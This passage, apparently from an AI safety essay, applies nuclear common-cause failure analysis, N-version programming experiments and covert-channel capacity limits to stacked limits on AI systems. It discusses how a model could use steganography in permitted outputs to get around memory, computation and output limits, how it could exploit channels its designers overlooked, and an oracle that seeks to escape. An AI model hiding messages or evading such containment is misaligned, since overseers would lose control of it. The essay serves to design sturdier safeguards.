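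Estimates also depend on how plants test their generators. A plant that tests one generator at a time, and checks the others only after a failure, produces different counts from a plant that tests them all together. In Degonish's calculations, the probability that a shared cause stops both generators in a pair from starting ranges from 13 to 32 in a million, depending on the test schedule and on whether the formula matches it.

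Degonish lists all six shared failure events in the table. The database attributes one each to an inadequate procedure, poor maintenance, a design error and a manufacturing error, and two to faults inside the generators. None was caused by flooding. The database also excludes joint failures that start in equipment outside the generators, so it would not count generators that stopped because their seawater pumps had flooded. Analysts are supposed to model such dependencies separately.

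These are the latest published figures of their kind, but Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, prefer a newer method that starts from a prior specific to each type of equipment, such as generators. Its estimates are about 10% to 70% lower for generators, pumps and some other equipment. The next update is to use data from 2011 to 2025.

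That update will have fewer failures to draw on. US plants recorded about 33 shared failures a year across all equipment from 1997 to 2001, but only about three a year from 2017 to 2020. Generators have also become less likely to fail to start, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Enhanced Component Performance Study*. Ma and colleagues warn that with so few shared failures, analysts may need a new method to produce meaningful estimates.

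### Separating failures by cause

An average over all causes can mislead someone who already knows the cause. If an inspector finds that a generator failed because a technician misread a procedure, the useful question is how often that kind of mistake affects the other generators too. The causal alpha factor method therefore calculates a separate factor for each of five groups of causes, which are component faults, design, environment, human error and everything else. For cause i, the formula is

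α_k,i = n_k,i / n_i,

where n_i is the number of failure events due to that cause and n_k,i is the number of those that disabled exactly k components. If analysts weight each factor by its cause's share of all failures, the average equals the ordinary alpha factor.

The chance of a shared failure can vary greatly by cause. When a pump fails to start, the chance that its partner fails with it is 1.07% averaged over all causes. Ma and colleagues put it at 1.52% for design, 1.94% for human error and 3.47% for environment. For extreme environmental stress, such as debris that a storm washes into a water intake, Wishart and colleagues report a factor of 0.219 for a pair, about ten times the average for all causes.

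Wishart and colleagues argue that analysts should exclude these extreme events from the failure statistics. A storm that clogs every intake has predictable consequences, so they would model it like a fire or an earthquake, by working out what it does to each piece of equipment, rather than treat it as a random breakdown that happens to affect several pumps. Fukushima Daiichi supports their argument, because a factor of about 1% is almost no help in predicting whether generators in a basement will fail when a 14-metre flood arrives.

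The method has practical problems too. The US database allows only one cause per failure, although many failures have several. Analysts have also coded the same event differently in different records, for example as a manufacturing error in one and wear in another. Splitting the small number of failures into five groups leaves some groups with very little data. Wishart and colleagues found that about a quarter of the estimates had an error factor (a measure of uncertainty) above 20, and 5% had one above 10,000. They would drop every estimate with an error factor above 20. Ma and colleagues also consider the causal estimates more uncertain than those that use a prior for each type of equipment.

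### Scoring beta without failure data

Many industries have no failure database. IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, lets engineers estimate β from a checklist instead. Assessors score the measures that protect a system against shared failures, such as physical separation, different technologies for different units, staff training and control of the environment. A higher score gives a lower β. Govardhan Rao and colleagues count 13 factors in the methods based on the standard.

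The standard treats failures that automatic diagnostics detect separately from those that stay hidden, because an early warning may give staff time to act before a second unit fails. The rate of dangerous shared failures is

λ_CC = λ_DU β + λ_DD β_D,

where λ_DU and λ_DD are the rates of dangerous undetected and detected failures, and β_D is the beta factor for detected ones. Suppose a unit has two undetected and eight detected failures per million hours, with β at 5% and β_D at 2%. Shared failures then occur at a rate of 2 × 0.05 + 8 × 0.02 = 0.26 per million hours.

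The checklist makes designers look for what their units have in common, which is probably its main value. The result is still an expert judgement expressed as a percentage. Govardhan Rao and colleagues note that the standard is general and leaves practitioners to work out how to apply it, so two careful teams could reach different values of β for similar systems.

### Applying the method to limits on AI

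The distinction between root cause and coupling factor also applies well to stacked limits on an AI system. In the earlier example of the predictor that hides messages in its forecasts, the root cause is the network's skill at steganography, and the coupling factor is the path that returns old forecasts to the network as inputs. Without that path, the hidden digits could still defeat the output limit, but not the limits on memory and computation. A designer can close the path without knowing whether the network has the skill, just as TEPCO could have moved its switchgear without knowing when a tsunami would come.

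The list of coupling factors also helps identify shared weaknesses. Scientist AI's guardrail, for example, relies on the same Predictor as the answers it checks, much like a backup generator with the same design fault as the first. Training a separate network for the guardrail would reduce the coupling, but perhaps by less than designers hope, because programs written by separate teams have failed on the same inputs.

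These numbers can't be applied to AI systems. The US estimates draw on 15 years of reports from a large fleet of reactors, and even so, the figure for generators that fail to start depends on a single shared event. Developers have no comparable record for limits on an AI system's memory, computation and output. They could score a system against a checklist like the one in IEC 61508, which might reveal an unnoticed return path, but they couldn't check the resulting β against experience.

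A network's abilities can also grow with each round of training, whereas a faulty maintenance procedure becomes no more likely to disable the generators after the plant moves one of them. The beta formula treats βQ as a constant. If βQ stood for the chance that a network can defeat all its limits, a new generation of networks might raise it from 0.0005 to 0.05, and the risk would rise about a hundredfold even though nobody had changed the limits.

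Wishart and colleagues' proposed treatment of extreme events is therefore a better guide for AI than an average β. Designers can assume that the network has a particular ability, such as steganography, and work out which limits would still hold. Before 2011, TEPCO could likewise have assumed a 14-metre flood and checked the height of each generator, pump and switchboard, without estimating how often such floods occur.

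## Programs written separately that failed on the same inputs

A spare generator protects a plant against wear because two machines seldom wear out in the same hour, but a spare copy of a program has the same mistakes as the original and gives the same wrong answer to the same input. In the 1970s computer scientists therefore proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to one specification without talking to each other. A computer then runs all the programs on every input and uses the majority's answer.

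The case for the method relied on multiplying the programs' failure probabilities, which assumes that the programs fail independently. Under that assumption, if each of three programs fails on one input in a thousand, at least two fail on the same input only about three times in a million. Independence looks like a safer assumption for programs than for generators, since programs do not share a basement, cooling water or a maintenance crew.

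### The 1986 experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the first large test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Leveson later criticized the Swiss cheese model for assuming independent barriers. Students in advanced computer science classes, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points that represent radar echoes, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

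All the students worked from the same specification, wrote in Pascal and received 15 worked examples. They could consult reference books but not each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests so that the screening would not filter out mistakes that several students had made.

Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed, or if it crashed. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, so they estimated that a million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of real use.

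The programs were very reliable individually, but their failures often coincided. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. The worst failed 9,656 times, or on just under 1% of the tests, and the average was about seven failures in 10,000 tests.

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
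| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

In total, two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs. To find out how many to expect by chance, Knight and Leveson took each program's failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇, and calculated the probability P₀ that no program fails on a given input and the probability P₁ that exactly one does:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

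The probability that two or more fail is then P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the observed failure rates, this comes to about 126 inputs in a million, a tenth of the actual number. The test statistic measures the gap in standard deviations:

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

where n is the number of tests and K the number with two or more failures. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. The experiment gave 100.51.

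Every common fault that Knight and Leveson initially found involved programs from both universities, so shared teachers do not explain the result. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, but would have done so only about twice if their failures had been independent.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Others had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson blamed these mistakes on gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and computer arithmetic, not on the specification.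 When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

### The dispute over the result

Supporters of N-version programming rejected the finding, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to invent the method, and three of his former students. They said the Virginia and Irvine programs came from a casual classroom exercise and predicted that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the result.

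The critics' main evidence was a later UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages. Its organisers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of these was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because a vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, and different faults can cause that. Many of the joint failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated and lay in different parts of the programs. The UCLA team had not published the failure data needed to test whether its programs failed independently.

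The UCLA experiments that did publish failure rates had much less reliable programs. It was also unclear whether more testing would have helped. In another study, Leveson and Timothy Shimeall had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused joint failures. A plausible reason is that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

Another objection concerned the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed if most of the programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. One critic, Mark Joseph, argued that the system gives a wrong result only when the wrong answers agree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no answer has also failed. Who is right depends on whether the system can stop safely. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two programs and disconnected if they disagreed, and a Swedish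 railway turned its signals red if its programs disagreed. Disagreement was useful in those systems, but an aircraft that needs a steering command cannot respond to it by stopping.

The strongest reply to the critics came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs, written at four universities using a development method close to UCLA's. The group that analysed the failures included John Kelly, one of the critics, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The critics were right, though, that the 1986 programs were small, at a few hundred lines each, and Knight and Leveson had said that their result might not extend to other applications.

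They had also never said that voting was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, complain that people often cite the experiment as a reason to avoid the method, although its data show a clear benefit. The average group of three programs failed about 40 times per million inputs, compared with about 700 for the average single program. The multiplication rule, which assumes independent failures, would have given about one per million. Some groups of three were also less reliable than some single programs.

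### The experiment repeated with AI

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, which use a language model to write, run and correct programs. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the screening. In a test on a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently.

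Most of the failures came from one mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, even though a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Using different programming languages often didn't prevent identical failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, there were 81 in which both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

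Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Much of that gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. When two of the three programs had made the common mistake, voting could not correct it, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models, most of them small, on a more varied set of tasks, 224 problems from programming contests. Groups of three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent, and 27% if all three came from the same model. Varying the programming language or instructions helped much less than varying the model. The programs were also more likely to fail together on edge cases,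 such as the largest input the problem allows.

A separately trained guardrail for Scientist AI might therefore help least on unusual inputs, which is where a check matters most.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

A year before the experiment appeared in full, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs can fail together even if their programmers share nothing but the task. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs people might write for the task that fail on input x. If two teams work separately, their programs fail independently on any given input x, so both fail with probability θ(x)².

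In use, though, the input varies. For an input X chosen at random, the probability that both programs fail is

E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X)),

where E stands for the average over all inputs and Var for the variance, a measure of how much the difficulty varies. The multiplication rule gives only the first term. A variance is never negative, so on average separately written programs can't do better than the rule predicts, and they do worse whenever some inputs are harder than others.

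Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small example. On 99% of the inputs, no program fails. On each of the rest, between 10% and 70% of programs fail. A program picked at random then fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail about 0.003% of the time, but in the example they both fail 0.37% of the time, more than a hundred times as often. If one program has failed, the input is almost certainly one that many programs fail on, so the chance that the other fails too rises from 0.58% to 64%.

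Nuclear engineers would call the problem itself the coupling factor here. Keeping the teams apart does not remove it, and writing better programs may not either, because the programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Excellent programs that failed only on a few hard inputs would not be independent, even though poor programs that failed on 30% of every kind of input would be.

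Eckhardt and Lee also calculated the effect on majority voting, assuming a plausible spread of difficulty in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and the hardest cause 10% of programs to fail. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, compared with five if the programs failed independently. On inputs where most programs fail, adding more programs makes a wrong majority more likely. In one of their examples, seven programs did better than any larger number.

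The model describes averages over all the programs that people might write, so two particular programs may do better or worse. Measuring θ(x) would require commissioning many programs and running them all on the same inputs, which nobody does outside an experiment. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers must measure the dependence between programs rather than assume that they fail independently. Such measurement may be impossible for the most demanding systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates these systems require, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

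### Making the programs differ

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, found a partial way out. In the earlier model, the programs differ only because different people happened to write them. A manager could instead require the teams to use different methods, such as different languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own hard inputs. If method A has difficulty θ_A(x) and method B has θ_B(x), a program from each fails on the same random input with probability

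E[θ_A(X) θ_B(X)] = E[θ_A(X)] × E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X)).

The last term, the covariance, replaces the variance. It is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. So two programs could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

Suppose half the inputs test geometry and half test timing. Programs written with method A fail on 18% of the geometry inputs and 2% of the timing inputs, while programs written with method B fail on 2% of the geometry inputs and 18% of the timing inputs. Every program fails on 10% of inputs overall, so if their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1% of inputs. Two programs written with method A fail together on 1.64% of inputs, while a pair with one program from each method fails together on 0.36%.

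Nobody can count on a negative covariance in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between methods from two experiments' data. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative for an experiment in which researchers had planted errors, a case that Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived.

Even with a positive covariance, using two equally good methods should on average be more reliable than using one, because the methods are unlikely to have exactly the same hard inputs. Littlewood and Miller proved that if a system fails only when all its programs fail, it is best to spread the programs as evenly as possible over the available methods. With five programs and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. The result assumes that the methods are equally reliable, and it does not apply to majority voting, where mixing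 methods can do harm. A very different but much weaker method may add more failures than its difference prevents.

The same mathematics applies to machines. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, built on a 1987 model by R. P. Hughes in which the operating environment takes the place of the input. If one emergency pump fails to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so a second pump of the same type is more likely to fail. Pumps of a different design may tolerate those conditions better. In an invented example with two types of component, a pair of type A fails 9.1% of the time, a pair of type B 7.6%, and a mixed pair 6.6%, which is still more than twice the 2.9% that independence would give.

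### Capability in place of difficulty

For stacked limits on an AI system, capability can take the place of the environment. This is an adaptation, since Littlewood's formula concerns machines and not AI. Let C be the system's capability, which the designer does not know exactly, and let p_i(C) be the probability that limit i fails against a system with that capability. If the limits fail independently once C is fixed, the probability that all n of them fail is

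P(all fail) = E[p₁(C) × p₂(C) × … × p_n(C)],

where E now averages over the capabilities the system might have. For two limits,

P(both fail) = E[p₁(C)] × E[p₂(C)] + Cov(p₁(C), p₂(C)).

The covariance cannot be negative if neither probability falls as capability rises. The more capable of any two systems is at least as likely to defeat each limit, so the differences between the systems' probabilities on the two limits never have opposite signs, and their product is never negative. If the two systems are independent random draws, the average of that product is exactly twice the covariance. The multiplication rule is therefore either right or too optimistic, and it is right only if at least one of the limits fails equally often at every level of capability.

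Suppose each of three limits fails 10% of the time on average. There is a 5% chance that the system has a capability, such as skill at steganography, that makes each limit fail 90% of the time. To keep the average at 10%, each limit must fail about 5.8% of the time against a system without the capability. The chance that all three fail is

0.05 × 0.9³ + 0.95 × 0.058³ ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7%, compared with 0.1% under the multiplication rule. Almost all of it comes from the first term, the case in which the system has the capability.

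| Number of limits | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.7% |

Adding a fourth limit of the same kind lowers the risk only from 3.7% to 3.3%, because a system with the capability gets past it nine times in ten. If one limit fails, the chance that the system has the capability rises from 5% to 45%, and the chance that a second limit fails rises from 10% to 44%.

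The designer gains much more from a fourth limit whose failure rate doesn't depend on how capable the system is, perhaps because its failures come from faulty wiring. If this limit also fails 10% of the time, it would cut the risk tenfold, from 3.7% to 0.37%. The two possible fourth limits would look equally good if each were measured alone, since both fail 10% of the time.

Littlewood and Miller's idea of different methods also has a counterpart here, because capability is not really a single quantity. If two limits fail as often as those in the example and the same skill defeats both, they fail together 4.4% of the time. If each takes a different skill to defeat, and the skills occur independently, the figure falls to 1%, the same as for limits that fail independently. If no system has both skills, it falls to 0.8%, slightly below the rate for independent failures. But general training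 may well improve many skills at once, which would increase the covariance. And if the network can see its old answers again, steganography alone gets around the limits on memory, computation and output.

The 5% and the 90% are invented, and the formula has two weaknesses. It assumes that the limits fail independently once the capability is fixed, but they could still share faulty software, which would make joint failure more likely. The 3.7% is also not the rate of failures to expect in use, because a network's capability stays the same from one query to the next until someone retrains it, whereas the difficulty in the software experiments changed with every input. The figure mostly reflects a 5% chance of having built a system that gets past all three limits in about 73% of its attempts. Tests would soon expose such a system if it used the capability while being tested.

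Littlewood suggests a way to replace invented figures with data, at least for machines. Engineers estimate how often each type of component fails in each environment, and separately how often each environment occurs. They can then predict how a new system will perform in a different mix of environments. AI developers could similarly test each safety constraint against models of different capability, and weight the results by how capable they expect the next model to be. The method works only if the data cover the environments the new system will operate in, and developers have no data on models more capable than those they have tested.

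## Bandwidth limits in secure computer systems

Developers cannot test models more capable than the ones they have, so they need some limits that hold without such tests. One candidate is a cap on the number of different outputs. If a system can answer only yes or no, each answer conveys at most one bit, however capable the system is. Such a cap is therefore a capability-independent limit, provided that it is correctly built and covers every channel. Computer security specialists have worked on limits of this kind since the 1970s and have had the most trouble with covering every channel.

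### Confined programs and plotting prisoners

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The program may do its job correctly and also pass the data to the program's owner, and the customer would usually see no sign of the leak. Preventing this is the confinement problem. Lampson started from the rule that a confined program must be memoryless, because a program with memory could collect the data and hand it over when its owner next called it. This rule closely resembles the requirement that Scientist AI's Predictor be stateless.

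Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are files and other records that the program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels convey information by design, such as the bill for the service, whose amount could encode something extra. Covert channels, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is, are not meant for communication. Cutting the program off completely would stop every leak, but Lampson thought this impractical, since even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can reveal something. The customer could instead fix in advance what goes into each channel, including the amount of the bill. Where that was too burdensome, the customer could accept some leakage and limit how much.

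In 1983 Gustavus Simmons described a similar problem using a story about two prisoners in separate cells who want to plan an escape. The warden agrees to pass on their letters but reads every one, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, traces this prisoners' problem to systems for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. The host country could decrypt each message from the monitoring equipment to check that it contained only the agreed data.

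Each of those messages also had r extra bits to prove that it was genuine, and Simmons showed that a dishonest sender could use some of them for a hidden message. Hiding l bits left only r − l for authentication. Some digital signature schemes, however, contained spare bits that could carry a hidden message without weakening authentication. A designer therefore has reason to remove any freedom that a format does not need. Postal censors did this by hand, and *On the limits of steganography* (1998) describes one who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, which drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?"

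### Capacity as a ceiling on any sender

The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which it can convey information reliably. Security engineers often call it bandwidth, though Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, object that the two are different quantities. If a channel delivers one of N different outputs without error, its capacity is log₂ N bits per use, so eight possible outputs give three bits. Noise can only lower the figure. The general formula for a channel whose uses don't affect each other is

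C = max [H(X) − H(X given Y)],

where X is what the sender transmits and Y is what the receiver gets. H(X) measures the receiver's uncertainty about X beforehand, and H(X given Y) measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The maximum covers every way of choosing what to send, so a cleverer sender can come closer to C but cannot exceed it.

Suppose, for example, that the secret is one of 1,024 equally likely keys and the receiver sees one of four possible outputs. Whatever code the sender and receiver have agreed on, the receiver can make only one guess for each output, so the guesses can be right for at most four keys, and the chance of success is at most 4 in 1,024. Better encryption or compression doesn't raise this limit, because there are still only four possible outputs.

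Researchers now apply the same count to AI. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) considers an AI agent whose messages must pass through a filter that reduces them to a fixed set D. Even if malicious instructions have taken over the agent, it can leak at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits per message, where |D| is the size of D. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) argue that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, a thief cannot have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method.

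### The Defense Department's thresholds

The US Defense Department tried to decide how much leakage to accept in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the criteria for secure computers that it published in 1983 and adopted as a standard in 1985. The guideline defines a covert channel more broadly than Lampson did, as any channel that a program can exploit to transfer information in violation of the system's security policy.

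| Leak rate | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | High; too fast for a system that anyone calls secure |
| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings |
| Over 1 bit per 10 seconds | The system should be able to record use of the channel, where possible |

The top figure was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. The guideline allows slow leaks because the methods that slow a covert channel often slow the computer for legitimate users too.

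An official handbook later described the lower two thresholds as "not justified based on any specific policy". The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) shows how much the acceptable leak rate depends on the data being protected. In one example, a leak of 10,000 bits per second from an archive of 10,000 satellite images of crops would release about 18 images an hour. That is less than 0.2% of the archive, which the guide treats as negligible. In another, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A leak of 0.1 bits per second would release a key in under 11 minutes, so the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, five million times lower than the tolerable rate for the images. Some channels can also run in parallel, so their combined rate may exceed the limit even when each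 channel is within it.

### Channels nobody counted

A bound on one channel does not limit another that the designers have overlooked. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls proving that the core of an experimental operating system satisfied the standard model of security. The system's designer then pointed out that a program with access to secrets could still signal to a program without access by using up the disk quota. The proof was sound, but models of that kind tracked who could read and write data and did not recognise such channels. Lampson had already warned that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

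The same problem arises with an AI that returns a probability to two decimal places. It has 101 possible answers, but its users may also see whether it refuses to answer and how long it takes. If they could distinguish eight different response times, the number of outcomes would rise from 101 to 808, and the capacity from 6.7 to 9.7 bits. Releasing every answer after the same delay would remove those three extra bits. A limit on computation makes this limit on output easier to enforce, since a single forward pass takes about as long whatever the answer is.

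A bandwidth cap limits only the channels that its designers counted. A more capable system is more likely to find one they missed, so how well the cap works depends partly on the system's capability.

### Short messages at low rates

Moskowitz and Kang showed that even a correct capacity figure can be misleading. In their main example, a channel delivers the first bit in one tick of a clock, the second in two ticks, the third in four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is n / (2ⁿ − 1), which falls towards zero as the message grows. The capacity is therefore zero, but the channel still delivers a four-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks. A channel that delivered 100 perfect bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards would also have zero capacity.

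Capacity describes long messages sent over long periods, so Moskowitz and Kang proposed adding a small message criterion, which defines what a system may leak by the message's length, how long it takes to send and how accurately it arrives. *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* makes a related distinction between systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise and systems that only a fast, continuous leak would compromise. Encryption keys are an example of the first kind of secret, and a satellite archive is an example of the second. AI companies have both. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) write in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that very low leak rates could slow the theft of a whole model but would not protect small secrets.

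### Counting the bits in a probability

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. If its answers are probabilities, the maximum information per answer depends on how finely the designers round them. Rounding to two decimal places leaves 101 possible values, so each answer can carry at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7, bits.

| Rounding | Possible answers | Bits per answer | Most that 1,000 answers can convey | Answers needed for a 64-bit key |
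|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three decimal places | 1,001 | 9.97 | 9,967 bits | 7 |
| Two decimal places | 101 | 6.66 | 6,658 bits | 10 |
| One decimal place | 11 | 3.46 | 3,459 bits | 19 |
| Four levels | 4 | 2 | 2,000 bits | 32 |
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 1,000 bits | 64 |

Coarser rounding reduces capacity less than proportionally, because the number of bits in each answer grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. Cutting the possible answers from 101 to four removes 96% of them but only 70% of the capacity. Cutting the number of answers that anyone collects from 1,000 to 100 removes 90% of the capacity.

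If old answers return to the oracle as inputs, these ceilings also apply to the memory it could gain. A thousand answers to two decimal places could store about 830 characters of ordinary text. A plan may need far less. Counting up to a million steps takes 20 bits, which fit into three answers at two decimal places or ten answers with four possible levels each. Rounding therefore reduces this memory, but only removing the return path eliminates it.

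Rounding also destroys information that people want. The Scientist AI guardrail may have to distinguish a 0.001 probability of harm from a 0.002 probability, but both round to 0.00. Designers could avoid this particular conflict by letting the guardrail use the exact figures and rounding only what leaves the system.

### When deviations cost accuracy

The ceiling assumes that the oracle may return any value on the list. An oracle trained for accuracy should have less room for hidden messages, since a properly posed question has one correct probability. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, base a defence for language models on a similar observation, that hiding information requires deviating from the expected output. If every deviation were detectable, the oracle would have no room for hidden messages, even though the ceiling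 would still be 6.7 bits.

The price of a deviation depends on how people score the answers. A common method is squared error. Let F be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, p the correct probability, and o the oracle's answer. The average error is then

E[(F − o)²] = p(1 − p) + (o − p)².

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so nobody can avoid it. The second is the error added by deviating, and it shrinks quickly as the deviation gets smaller. An answer that is off by 0.10 adds 0.01 to the average error, while one that is off by 0.01 adds only 0.0001.

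Suppose the designers could guarantee that no answer lowers the oracle's score by more than 0.0001. If the correct probability were 0.60, the oracle could return only 0.59, 0.60 or 0.61. Three choices allow at most 1.6 bits per answer, so 1,000 answers could hide about 1,600 bits instead of 6,700. A tolerance of 0.0025 would allow eleven choices, or at most 3.5 bits per answer.

Comparing forecasts with events gives only a very weak guarantee of this kind. When p is 0.60, the unavoidable error is 0.24, which is 2,400 times the error added by a deviation of 0.01. Even with a perfect forecaster for comparison, it would take about 38,000 questions with known outcomes before the added error was likely to stand out from chance by two standard deviations. Designers can therefore rely on the smaller room only as far as they trust the oracle's training, whereas the ceiling doesn't depend on that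 trust.

Another bound compares the system with a safe one instead of with the correct answer. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) shows that if a system's risk is at most R times that of a safe system, it can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits beyond what the safe system reveals. For R = 3 the limit is two bits, no matter how many outputs are possible. Applying the bound requires having a safe system to compare with.

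### The low-bandwidth oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and could give at least one answer that would lead people to release it. If the oracle can say anything, it will choose that answer. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats a similar, older warning that isolating a misaligned AI as an oracle offers little guarantee of safety.

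In their low-bandwidth design, the oracle must choose from a short list of answers that the designers know or strongly believe to be safe, in the extreme case only yes and no. If no answer on the list leads to escape, a more intelligent oracle cannot add one that does. Designers who want more general answers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. That estimate is the weak point because it depends on what a very capable system could persuade people to do with a few words.

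Even an answer from a safe list can cause what it predicts, as a forecast of a bank run can. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer does not change when the answer is published.

Answers that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. Suppose the designers trust any five-bit message, of which there are 32, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for five bits each, but the two halves might form a dangerous message that nobody had checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can verify the first half and reward the first oracle before they ask the second. An oracle must also care only about the reward for its next answer, or it could spread a dangerous message over many harmless ones. People can easily inspect a list of 101 probabilities, but ten such answers have about 10²⁰ combinations. The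 cap on each answer holds however capable the oracle is, but safety over a long series also depends on what training has taught the oracle to care about.

Very short answers can still be useful. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg and colleagues let a small language model ask a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions about each problem. Among problems that the small model had failed and the stronger one could solve, this corrected 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. The ten bits explain only part of this improvement. On the easier tests, the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, and the stronger model could see the correct solution when it replied. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the most capable models might communicate only through such answers, while a weaker model writes the text that users see.

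The experiment also shows why a bit count is a poor measure of harm. A few bits can achieve more when the receiver already has most of the sender's information. If a later query to an oracle includes one of its earlier answers, the sender and receiver have the same weights, and one bit could be enough to select which of two learned policies the later instance follows.

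## Hidden encoding in a language model's permitted outputs

The strongest version of the common-mode argument needs only one skill. In the earlier example of coded forecasts, the predictor gets around all three limits using only steganography when it receives its old answers as input. How much memory and computation those answers could add depends on how language models work.

### Old answers as memory

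Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process each token through a fixed stack of layers and can draw on all the tokens before it. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) points out that this architecture lacks the rewritable memory that a general-purpose computer needs. A model can make up for this by generating intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, and reading them before it answers.

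*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that chain-of-thought tokens in one small language model stored intermediate values on two artificial tasks, much as variables do in a program. The paper offers no theoretical proof, and larger models may use their written reasoning differently on ordinary problems.

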